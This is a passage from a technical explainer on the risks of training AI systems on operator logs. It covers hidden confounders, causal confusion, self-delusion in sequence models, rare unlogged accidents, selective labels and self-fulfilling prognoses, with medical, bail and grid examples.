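A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the last example, arrows run from asthma to both the choice of care and survival, and from the choice of care to survival. The doctor knew about the asthma, but the model has no input for it. The graph is the same when the unrecorded cause is a decision to give a dying patient only comfort care.

A hidden cause that the operator doesn't know about can't be the operator's reason for acting, but it can change the action that the log records. Suppose an electrical fault makes infusion pumps deliver less of a drug than doctors ordered, and also disrupts the patients' ventilators. The fault then affects survival both through the dose and through the ventilators, so low doses will look more harmful than they are. A model that copies the delivered doses will also reproduce the low ones as if doctors had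 chosen them.

The two kinds of confounding can occur together. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline staff who set profit margins based on what they know about seasons and events, which the dataset omits. Operating costs that the staff don't know at the time then raise or lower the actual ticket price. A model that copies the staff should infer the season and disregard cost fluctuations. Interviews with the staff could recover what they knew about seasons and events, but not the operating costs.

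### When copying still works

Copying is safest when the model has every input the operator used and no hidden factor affects the action. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) proved in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that, under these conditions, a model that matches the operator's decisions also matches the operator's results. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the performance guarantees of standard imitation methods depend on these conditions.

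One example of this failure uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings show the speeds and positions of cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also watched. In a simplified version, the right action depends on whether the light is on, which can't be inferred from the recorded positions. The driver always scores 1. A model that exactly matches how often the driver took each action in each recorded situation scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

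Zhang and colleagues also worked out exactly when a copy can succeed without all of the operator's information. Let $X$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ some set of inputs that the model has. First, erase the arrows leading out of $X$, so that any remaining connection between $X$ and $Y$ comes from something other than the effect of the action. The causal graph guarantees that a copy can match the operator's results if, and only if, some choice of $Z$ blocks every remaining connection:

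$$(X \perp Y \mid Z)_{G_{\underline{X}}},$$

where $G_{\underline{X}}$ is the graph without the erased arrows. The model should then copy how often the operator took each action given $Z$, and use no other inputs.

In the motorway example, the tail light connects the driver's action with the outcome, and no available input blocks that connection. If the light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, there would be nothing to block. A missing reason can therefore be harmless. For example, a dispatcher may choose between two equivalent breakers out of habit, and a model can copy the choice even if the reason is not in its data.

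Sometimes the criterion requires developers to leave an input out. In a second motorway test, the model could also use the braking of a car in the next lane. That car's driver responded to the same tail light, and the weather affected both the braking and the outcome. Once a model takes the braking into account, the light and the weather become statistically linked. For example, if the neighbour braked while the light was off, bad weather is a more likely explanation. This creates a new statistical link between action and outcome. The copy's outcomes differed from the expert's by 0.0018 (0 is a perfect match) when the front car's speed was the only input, and by 0.2937 when the model used both inputs.

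Most operators make a series of decisions. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the criterion to such series by working backwards from the last decision. Each decision must either have a suitable set of inputs or have no effect on the outcome once the model has made the later ones. Suppose a doctor chose a starting dose because of a symptom that nobody recorded, but a later test reveals the same condition. If the starting dose has no lasting effect, a model can still match the doctor's results by basing the second dose on the test alone.

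Their algorithm can also report that copying is impossible. They give the example of a driver who responds to car horns, which a system with only cameras cannot detect. If the positions of the surrounding cars determine when a horn sounds, a system with a full view can match the driver's score of 1. If the system lacks a side camera, no policy can score above 0.5. Ordinary training would still produce a policy, with no warning that information was missing.

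Someone has to draw the causal graph from knowledge of the work, and the guarantee holds only if the graph is right. The guarantee also concerns results over many cases, so a copy may match the operator's overall death rate while treating individual patients differently.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Shao and colleagues deal with both kinds of hidden cause by using the history of each case. They assume that the recorded action $a_t$ is what the expert intended plus random noise, and that the noise at one moment is unrelated to noise $k$ steps earlier. The history up to $k$ steps ago, $h_{t-k}$, then has no connection with the current noise, but it still helps to predict the current situation. They search for a policy $\pi$ whose errors average zero whatever that older history was:

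$$E[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Ordinary copying fits the action to the full history $h_t$. Because that history already contains traces of the noise, copying learns some of the noise as if the expert had intended it. The new method avoids this and can still use the history to infer part of what the expert knew, such as the season.

In a simulated ticket-pricing task and three simulated robot tasks, each with 20,000 recorded steps, this method came closest to the expert. Ordinary behaviour cloning did little better than random choices in the pricing task, even with the full history. The method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method did about as well at pricing as one that ignored the expert's extra knowledge. Developers generally can't verify the right value of $k$ from the data. Shao and colleagues say the method doesn't suit every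 setting, especially healthcare, where hidden factors seldom act as simple added noise. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a method that also learns from fixed logs and addresses both hidden confounders and errors in the recorded situation.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) studied longer, harder tasks by training simulated robots to copy an expert program through mazes. The expert received the direction an ant-like robot was facing, while its imitators had only a compass disturbed by an unmeasured wind. For a human-shaped robot, hidden tremors similarly disturbed a vibration sensor. Some methods used every input, and others used the causal graph to exclude the disturbed sensor. The researchers then changed the wind or tremors and measured how often each robot reached its goal.

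| Maze | Expert | Best method without the disturbed sensor | Behaviour cloning without it | Behaviour cloning with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Human-shaped, medium | 33.8% | 24.7% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Human-shaped, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Before conditions changed, methods performed about equally well with and without the disturbed sensor, and the sensor sometimes appeared to help. A test on records from the same place and period can therefore miss the problem.

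The results are less encouraging for operator logs than the third column suggests. The strongest methods practised in the simulator, but a hospital or control room can't let a system practise on real patients or a live grid. Behaviour cloning needs only records, but even with the right inputs it reached 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze and only 31% in the medium maze for the human-shaped robot. The researchers also knew the correct graph because they had built the hidden causes into the tasks.

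### Why more inputs can make copying worse

A model trained on an operator's log can be misled by an input even when the log contains everything the operator used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This predicts the driver's recorded behaviour well, because a driver who is braking usually continues for a while. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that waits for the light won't start braking. The paper calls this mistake causal misidentification, or causal confusion. A model trained with the dashboard hidden has to respond instead to what made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian.

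De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the inputs. The resulting models predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly, but they either needed far more data to perform well or failed altogether. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A model given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

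A model trained on operator logs can easily make the same mistake, because many logged actions just continue the previous one. If staff leave a dose unchanged in 95% of rows, a model that always repeats the previous dose is 95% accurate but never starts or stops a treatment. Developers can check for this by scoring the model only on rows where the operator changed something.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then finding the right subset by trying out policies or asking an expert what to do in selected situations. In two simple tasks, trying out policies worked within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also helped in those tasks, but was ineffective in the video games. For patients, only asking an expert is acceptable, and the evidence for that method is weaker. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026)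 describes causal confusion as an ongoing hazard, because nobody has shown that a fix for one form of it works on another.

### When a model's own actions become false evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it, as a language model does with words. Developers can train one on whole treatment histories or trading sessions and let it act by doing whatever it predicts the operator would do next. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) identified an error this can cause, which they call self-delusion.

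In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, because every choice in the records was made by an expert who knew where the prize was.

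The model uses $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$, where $\theta$ is the box with the prize and $a$ is the box opened. This is correct when the expert chose the box, but when the model chose it, the correct value is $P(\theta = a \mid do(a)) = 1/2$. Here $do(a)$ means that the action was set from outside, so it carries no information about its usual causes.

The error can grow with repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Whenever a model trained on this expert chooses machine 3, the odds that machine 3 is the best one rise sixfold relative to any other machine, because the expert was six times as likely to choose the best machine as any other. If machine 3 then fails to pay, the odds fall only to a third of that new level, which is still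 double what they were before the choice. In three trial runs of 20 rounds each, this model settled mainly on a wrong machine in two. When the researchers stopped the model from treating its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in all three.

An AI system in a hospital could make the same mistake. Doctors usually start antibiotics because they suspect an infection. If the system starts them on weak grounds and later reads its own order as if a doctor had written it, it will treat the order as evidence of infection and a reason to continue.

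Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose its own actions during training, while an expert who knows the hidden facts supplies the action they would have taken at each step. They described learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem, which more data can't solve without assumptions about what is hidden. Shao and colleagues' method is one attempt to supply such assumptions. Confounding is negligible when the recorded observations reveal most of what the expert knew. In any case, a log should mark which actions came from the system, so that developers don't later train on them as if they were an operator's.

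### What a practitioner can do

The most direct remedy is to record the missing reason. A hospital can add a short field for why a doctor sent a patient to intensive care, and a control room can do the same for switching actions. Drawing a causal graph first with people who know the work shows which reasons also affect the outcome and so are worth recording. This assumes that staff know their reasons and enter them honestly at the time, and that no other important reason goes unrecorded, including anything staff didn't notice.

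Random assignment would break the link between the reason and the action, but Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care is usually unethical. Sometimes circumstances provide a natural experiment instead. Suppose that at another hospital every asthma patient with pneumonia goes to intensive care when beds are free, and 5% die. When the unit is nearly full, only half go, and 12.5% die. The estimated benefit of intensive care, in percentage points, is the change in deaths divided by the change in the share who receive it:

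$$\frac{12.5 - 5}{1 - 0.5} = 15.$$

This matches the difference between 20% and 5% in the earlier example. Strictly, it applies only to patients whose care depended on the number of beds. Statisticians call the number of free beds an instrument. An instrument must change the action, be unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affect the outcome only through the action. An auditor can confirm the first condition from the log, but needs knowledge of the hospital to judge the other two. If staff in a full unit are exhausted and give everyone worse care, the estimate is wrong.

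Without a natural experiment, an analyst can still bound the effect of a hidden confounder. Suppose 8% of treated patients die, against 12% of untreated patients who look similar in the log, and staff suspect that frailty explains the difference. If frailty adds $\delta$ to the risk of death, with or without treatment, and is more common among untreated patients by $\gamma$, it accounts for $\delta\gamma$ of the gap. A frailty effect of 20 points and a difference in frequency of 20 points would explain all of it, since $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. If the frailty effect is still 20 points but clinicians are sure that the frequencies differ by no more than 10 points in either direction, the benefit of treatment lies between two and six points. The bound depends on these limits being correct, and they have to come from outside the log. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the log doesn't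 justify training an AI to take the action. A hidden confounder can also distort a reward calculated from recorded outcomes, so the same check is useful there.

Developers can also leave some decisions to people instead of training the system to make them. A grid system might recommend routine switching but let dispatchers decide on any action that depends on phone calls from repair crews. This is sensible when the causal graph shows that copying is impossible, or when nobody can say why operators acted as they did. It assumes that the system can recognise such cases and that a person with the missing information will be there to decide. A triage tool that sends patients home before a doctor has seen them doesn't meet the second condition.

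## Missing outcomes and accidents that never happened

A log can be accurate and include the reason for every action, yet contain no evidence of the harm that a practice will eventually cause. The harm may be so rare that it hasn't happened yet, or an earlier decision may have kept anyone from seeing the outcome. Both are forms of survivorship bias, which also occurs when failed funds drop out of market data or crimes go unrecorded.

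### Accidents too rare for the log

Take a shortcut that causes an accident once in every 10,000 uses on average. Operators have used it 5,000 times, and every use carries the same independent risk. The chance that the log contains no accident is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61.$$

If 100 hospitals each had a log like this, about 61 of the logs would show no accidents, although the group would have had about 50 in total. Personal experience is no more reliable, since a dispatcher who took the shortcut twice a week for 40 years would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing it cause an accident.

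A clean record does put some limit on the danger. After $n$ uses without an accident, an analyst can be 95% confident that the accident rate $p$ is no higher than about $3/n$. This result, called the rule of three, comes from setting the chance of no accidents in $n$ uses, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% and solving for $p$, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 5,000 uses the limit is 6 in 10,000, six times the true rate. The 24 safe shuttle flights before *Challenger* rule out only a loss rate above about 12%.

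The risk matters more once software repeats the shortcut at many sites. A system that takes it a million times a year would cause about 100 accidents a year on average, and the clean log is compatible with as many as 600. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million uses without an accident.

Rewards calculated from such a log are also wrong. If the shortcut saves 10 minutes per use, and an accident happens once in 10,000 uses and loses the equivalent of 500,000 minutes, the true average is a loss of 40 minutes per use. A log of 5,000 uses with no accidents gives an average gain of 10 minutes, so offline reinforcement learning would favour the shortcut. There is a 30% chance that the log contains exactly one accident, which gives an average loss of 90 minutes. A log of this size always gives the wrong average, because the average would be correct only if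 the log contained half an accident.

The rule of three also assumes that future uses resemble past ones. If the shortcut fails only in severe cold and the log covers only mild winters, the real rate could be far above the limit. The same is true if a system takes the shortcut in situations where experienced operators would have avoided it.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

A log has selective labels when past decisions determined which outcomes could be observed. The standard example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that person before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) both use this example.

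Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ the information available to the model and $D$ the earlier human decision, where $D=1$ means release. Developers want to estimate $P(Y \mid X)$, the risk for everyone with a given record. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on the observed outcomes instead estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, the risk for people a judge had already thought safe enough to release.

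The difference can be large. Imagine 1,000 defendants with identical records. Half have a stable home, which the judge learns in court but nobody enters in the log. Of these, 10% would miss their hearing if released, compared with 50% of the others. The judge releases 450 people with a stable home and 50 without, and 70 of these 500 miss their hearings. The model learns a risk of 14%, and a test on other released defendants gives the same figure. If a court relied on the model and released all 1,000, it should expect 300 missed hearings instead of the 140 the model predicts.

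Recording the defendants' housing would fix this example, but some gaps remain even when the log contains everything the judge knew. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release if police arrested them for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order. If judges never release a group, the log has no outcomes for it, and the model predicts that group's outcomes by extrapolating from other people.

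### Heart attacks and the patients nobody tested

Selective labels can even reverse a model's ranking, so that the people it rates as most at risk are the safest. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this in models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. The models used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, an invasive examination they reserve for patients they already suspect of having the syndrome.

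The researchers used emergency department records from an urban teaching hospital, including 4,818 ECGs from catheterised patients. They trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Another 102,925 ECGs came from patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, so their diagnosis was unknown. For these patients, the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted a major adverse cardiovascular event within 30 days. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

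Schubert and colleagues trace the reversal to cases that an ECG can't reveal. Unstable angina, one form of the syndrome, can occur with a normal ECG. A doctor who sends a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation usually has another reason for concern, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore becomes a sign of hidden disease. If $a$ is the chance that doctors test a patient who has hidden disease and $b$ the chance that they test one who doesn't, both for the same ECG, then

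$$\text{odds of hidden disease among tested patients} = \text{odds among all patients} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

In one version of their simulation, 70% of cases leave no trace on the ECG. A warning sign that the model doesn't receive appears in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the rest. Doctors test 90% of patients with the warning sign. Among patients without it, they test 5% of those with the most normal ECGs and 90% of those with the most abnormal. For the most normal ECG, $a$ is 0.815 and $b$ is 0.135, so being tested multiplies the odds of hidden disease by six. For the most abnormal ECG, $a$ and $b$ are equal and the odds don't change. These settings imply the following risks of disease, visible or hidden.

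| ECG | Tested patients | Untested patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most normal | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% |

A model that learned the middle column perfectly would rank untested patients in the wrong order. In the simulation, the order reversed only when testing was selective and a substantial share of cases were undetectable.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained separate models for each form of the syndrome on records from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient had undergone catheterisation, and applied them to the untested patients at the first hospital. Models for three kinds of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for later cardiac events. The model for unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310. Of the patients it scored in the lowest tenth, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. A model for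 all forms combined had an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than guessing.

The cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnosis, because a missed case may not lead to an event and an event can have other causes. Doctors may also have decided against the procedure for some very frail patients, which would raise the number of events among people the models scored low. Still, the proposed mechanism would produce this contrast between the heart attack models and the angina model.

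A common correction for selective labels gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In the simulation, weights calculated from the ECG alone left the AUROC among untested patients unchanged at 0.378. Weights that also used the hidden warning sign raised it to 0.638. Training the model to predict only disease that an ECG can detect did equally well, but it requires labels that distinguish this disease from disease an ECG can't detect.

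### Records that confirm a prognosis

A decision can also change the outcome that staff then record. Many patients remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no meaningful recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The log then contains a poor prognosis followed by a death, whether or not the prognosis was correct.

If doctors withdraw treatment from 100 such patients with the same bad test result, the log contains 100 deaths, even if 10 of the patients would have woken up with continued treatment. An analyst who applied the rule of three would conclude that at most 3% of such patients could recover. But nobody treated any of these patients long enough to find out, so $n$ is zero and the log sets no upper limit on the recovery rate.

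*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that almost all deaths from brain injury at the hospital it studied followed withdrawal of care. Doctors withdrew life support from most or nearly all patients with a poor or very likely poor prognosis, which the study considers consistent with guidelines. They also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. To support the guidelines, the study cites a large evaluation in which no patient recovered after two kinds of test had both indicated a poor outcome. That result would occur if the tests were reliable, but also if doctors withdrew treatment early from everyone who failed them. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how long those patients stayed on life support.

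Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, measured how much this problem affects a prediction model. They studied 2,497 patients admitted to one American hospital between 2010 and 2022 who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 patients, nobody could know whether the brain would have recovered, because 867 died after doctors withdrew life support and 562 had organ failure or a further arrest first. Of the 1,068 patients with a known outcome, 726 recovered and 342 did not.

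Both simple ways of handling the unknown cases have a serious flaw. If developers count them all as failures to recover, the model largely learns when doctors give up. If developers leave them out, the model learns from a group in which 68% of patients recovered and applies what it learned to people who were generally much sicker.

Shen and colleagues instead used estimates that Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had collected for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*. Three to five experts had read a summary of each unknown case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Most estimates were 1% or less, but some were much higher. Shen and colleagues trained a series of neural networks that varied in how much influence they gave these estimates. The networks in the last two rows below also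 put extra weight on patients known to have done badly.

| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

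The AUROC hardly differs between the three models, so a developer who looked only at that column would think them interchangeable. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, with 0 for a perfect forecast. Predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25. The model that agrees best with the experts scores worse than that on patients whose outcomes are known. It agrees with them partly because it predicts a low chance of recovery for nearly everyone, including many who recovered.

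A model's agreement with the experts is weak evidence that its predictions are right, because the experts may share the treating doctors' pessimism, and few of them will have seen patients with the worst signs receive months of treatment.

### Accurate models that do harm

Deploying a prediction model can start the same cycle. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

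An invented example shows why a routine accuracy check would miss this. There are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones lived for six months, and the model's AUROC was 0.60. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow tumours, but without it only 20 of the patients with fast tumours live that long. After deployment, patients with fast tumours no longer receive it, so 20 more die, and the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

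Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours and the new figure is 20%. It wouldn't show whether the change was good. A model's predictions also turn out wrong when it identifies people at high risk and staff then save them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for treatment decisions, because either no one's treatment changed or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect.

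Their proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past practice of treating everyone or no one. This is enough to show that good accuracy after deployment doesn't establish safety. They recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### When missing failures make a system safer

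The absence of failures from a log can sometimes help. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on logs after replacing the correct rewards with zeros, random numbers or their own negatives. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. The resulting policies often did better than both the policy that had produced the log and a model that imitated it, and they kept the robot upright for longer. A few beat policies trained on the correct rewards.

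This result depends on two conditions. One is a pessimistic algorithm, meaning one that assigns a low value to any action that could lead to situations missing from the log. The other is a log whose gaps fall in useful places. The robot recordings stopped when the robot fell, so they contained nothing about what happens afterwards. A policy that has to stay within familiar situations must therefore keep the robot on its feet, whatever the rewards are. Mathematically, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving

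$$\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to never leaving the situations and actions in the log},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong. If every policy that meets the constraint is good, a wrong reward does little damage.

Imitation lacks this protection because it copies actions one step at a time. In a small grid world where an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, the recordings ended early whenever the agent touched lava. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key under all three wrong rewards, while an imitator failed. Each step the imitator copied was in the log, but a series of those steps could still end in the lava.

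Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies, and many of them failed. Wrong rewards did more damage when the log came from a varied mix of policies, because a new policy could stay within the logged behavior in many ways, some of them bad. In a running task where every recording lasted exactly 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards were mostly no better than imitation. CQL, a popular method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking task where more pessimistic methods often succeeded.

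For operator logs, the protection covers only unfamiliar dangers. A shortcut that appears 5,000 times without an accident is one of the most familiar actions in the log, so pessimism won't steer an algorithm away from it. Record length can also mislead. An intensive-care record ends when the patient either dies or recovers and leaves. Unless developers mark discharge as a success, an algorithm that favours long records might learn to keep people in intensive care. Li and colleagues warn that the gaps in a log may conflict with what its users want, in which case even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour.

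### Ways to recover what is missing

If decision-makers differ in strictness and cases reach them at random, the lenient ones reveal outcomes that the strict ones would have hidden. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss their hearings, while a strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100 and 12 of them miss theirs. An analyst can have an algorithm remove the 20 riskiest defendants from the lenient judge's 90, leaving 70. If only nine of those 70 missed their hearings, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and every outcome in the comparison is known. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues used this method on bail records and found that algorithms could outperform some judges. The method can't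 assess an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained.

Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of a judge as an instrument and ask when it reveals the risk for everyone. With two judges, their formula divides the difference in missed hearings by the difference in releases:

$$\frac{0.18 - 0.12}{0.90 - 0.70} = 0.30.$$

This equals the risk for all defendants only if the hidden factors that make release depend more on the judge for some defendants are unrelated to their risk. That can't be true here, because 18 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants missed their hearings and 10 have unknown outcomes, so the overall rate must lie between 18% and 28%. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many uses and give a method for training models on bounds like these instead.

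Knowledge from outside the log can narrow the bounds. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) have the analyst state how far the risk among unselected people could differ from the risk among selected people with the same recorded features. The released defendants above missed 20% of hearings. If court staff are sure that the rate among the 10 detained would have been between 20% and 60%, the overall rate is between 20% and 24%. In the researchers' study of loan applications to an Australian bank, changing such assumptions substantially altered which applicants appeared risky. They also calculated how large the hidden difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion, so that staff can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

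Even wide bounds can answer a practical question. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an analyst can sometimes construct a replacement for an existing algorithm that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The result applies to particular measures of accuracy and fairness. Missing outcomes also affect any attempt to evaluate a new policy from old records because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data come from the decision system that the new policy is meant to improve.

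Developers can fill in missing outcomes with experts' best guesses. They can ask experts about individual cases or use decisions on which operators almost always agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the second approach on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The county learned whether a child later went into care only if a call worker had referred the case for investigation. Where a model estimated less than a 5% chance of investigation, the researchers recorded the case as one with no placement in care. This made little difference on the real data, which contained few such cases. It helped considerably on partly artificial data with many of them, where a model trained only on observed outcomes generalised badly to cases that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed.

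The method assumes that operators who agree are right, so it would treat an unsafe habit as correct if every operator shared it. A safer use is to compare a model of the operators' decisions with a model of the outcomes. Where operators confidently dismissed cases that the outcome model rates as risky, either the operators or the outcome model is wrong, and someone should investigate.

None of these methods helps with an accident that is absent because it is rare. Near-miss reports can, by splitting the risk into two parts that are easier to estimate:

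$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{near miss}) \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{near miss}).$$

If staff reported 50 near misses in 5,000 uses of the shortcut, and engineering tests suggest that one in 100 near misses would end in an accident, the estimated accident rate is 1 in 10,000 uses, even though the log contains no accidents. This estimate is too low if staff report only some near misses, and it omits accidents that happen without warning.

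Simulated failures can supply the missing examples. For each situation in which dispatchers used the shortcut, engineers can simulate the loss of a further power line and calculate whether the grid would hold. Developers then have to weight these examples by how often the failure really happens. If they add 500 simulated accidents to 5,000 real uses, and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, each simulated accident should count one-thousandth as much as a real use. Otherwise the system will learn to avoid the shortcut even where it is the least dangerous choice. Simulation works best where people understand the physics, as with power flow. It is less reliable for patients, and it can't produce kinds of failure that the simulator's designers left out.

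When a test is cheap and safe, staff can collect the missing outcomes by testing a random sample of the people they would normally leave untested. If 300 such tests find no disease, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the disease rate in that group. Invasive tests such as catheterisation are too risky for this, so developers have to follow untested patients through later records, as Schubert and colleagues did.

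## Choosing what to train on: copying, filtering, correcting or optimising

Once an auditor has marked the unsafe habits in a log and the gaps that nobody can fill, developers have to decide how much of the log a model should learn. They have five basic options, and many systems combine several.

| Option | What speaks for it | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy everything | Uses all the data and averages out individual slips | Repeats habits that most operators share |
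| Copy selected operators or cases | Keeps better practice where the log contains it | Can select for luck or easy cases; no help if everyone has the habit |
| Remove, reweight or correct bad examples | Targets a known habit and keeps the rest of the log | Misses habits that nobody has identified; can skew the mix of cases |
| Optimise an outcome | Can improve on every operator | Depends on the choice of outcome; the log holds little evidence about rare actions |
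| Add hard limits | Applies whatever the model has learned | Covers only dangers that someone has written down and the system can detect |

### What copying does to errors

Copying works well against errors that operators make independently. Suppose nine operators judge the same case, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. Their majority is wrong only if at least five of them err, which happens about 10% of the time:

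$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{9-k}\approx 0.10.$$

A log usually contains only one operator's decision per case, but a model that recommends the most common action among similar cases works much like a vote among operators.

The benefit mostly disappears if operators find the same cases hard. Suppose a quarter of cases are difficult, and each operator gets 90% of those wrong and 10% of the rest wrong. Each operator still errs in 30% of cases, but the majority now errs in 25%, because it is wrong about nearly every difficult case.

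Unsafe habits tend to be errors that many operators share. If 70% of operators take a shortcut, a model that always picks the likeliest action takes it every time, while one that picks actions in proportion to their probabilities takes it 70% of the time. Language models often fall in between, because developers sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.7 would raise the 70% to 77%. An auditor therefore needs to know how the software turns probabilities into an action, as well as which data the developers used.

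### Models that beat the judges they copy

The best evidence for copying comes from psychology. Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who each judged from personality-test scores whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to that person's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgements correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31.

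A weighted sum applies the psychologist's rule the same way to every patient. It leaves out the lapses of attention that lead a person to judge two similar patients differently, so the copy can be slightly more accurate than the psychologist.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the psychologists' weights contributed little. On the same task, weights with the right sign but a random size gave a correlation of 0.30, equal weights gave 0.34, and weights fitted to the actual diagnoses gave 0.46. The psychologists' useful knowledge was mainly which scores mattered and in which direction. If they had been wrong about a direction, their models would have applied that mistake to every patient.

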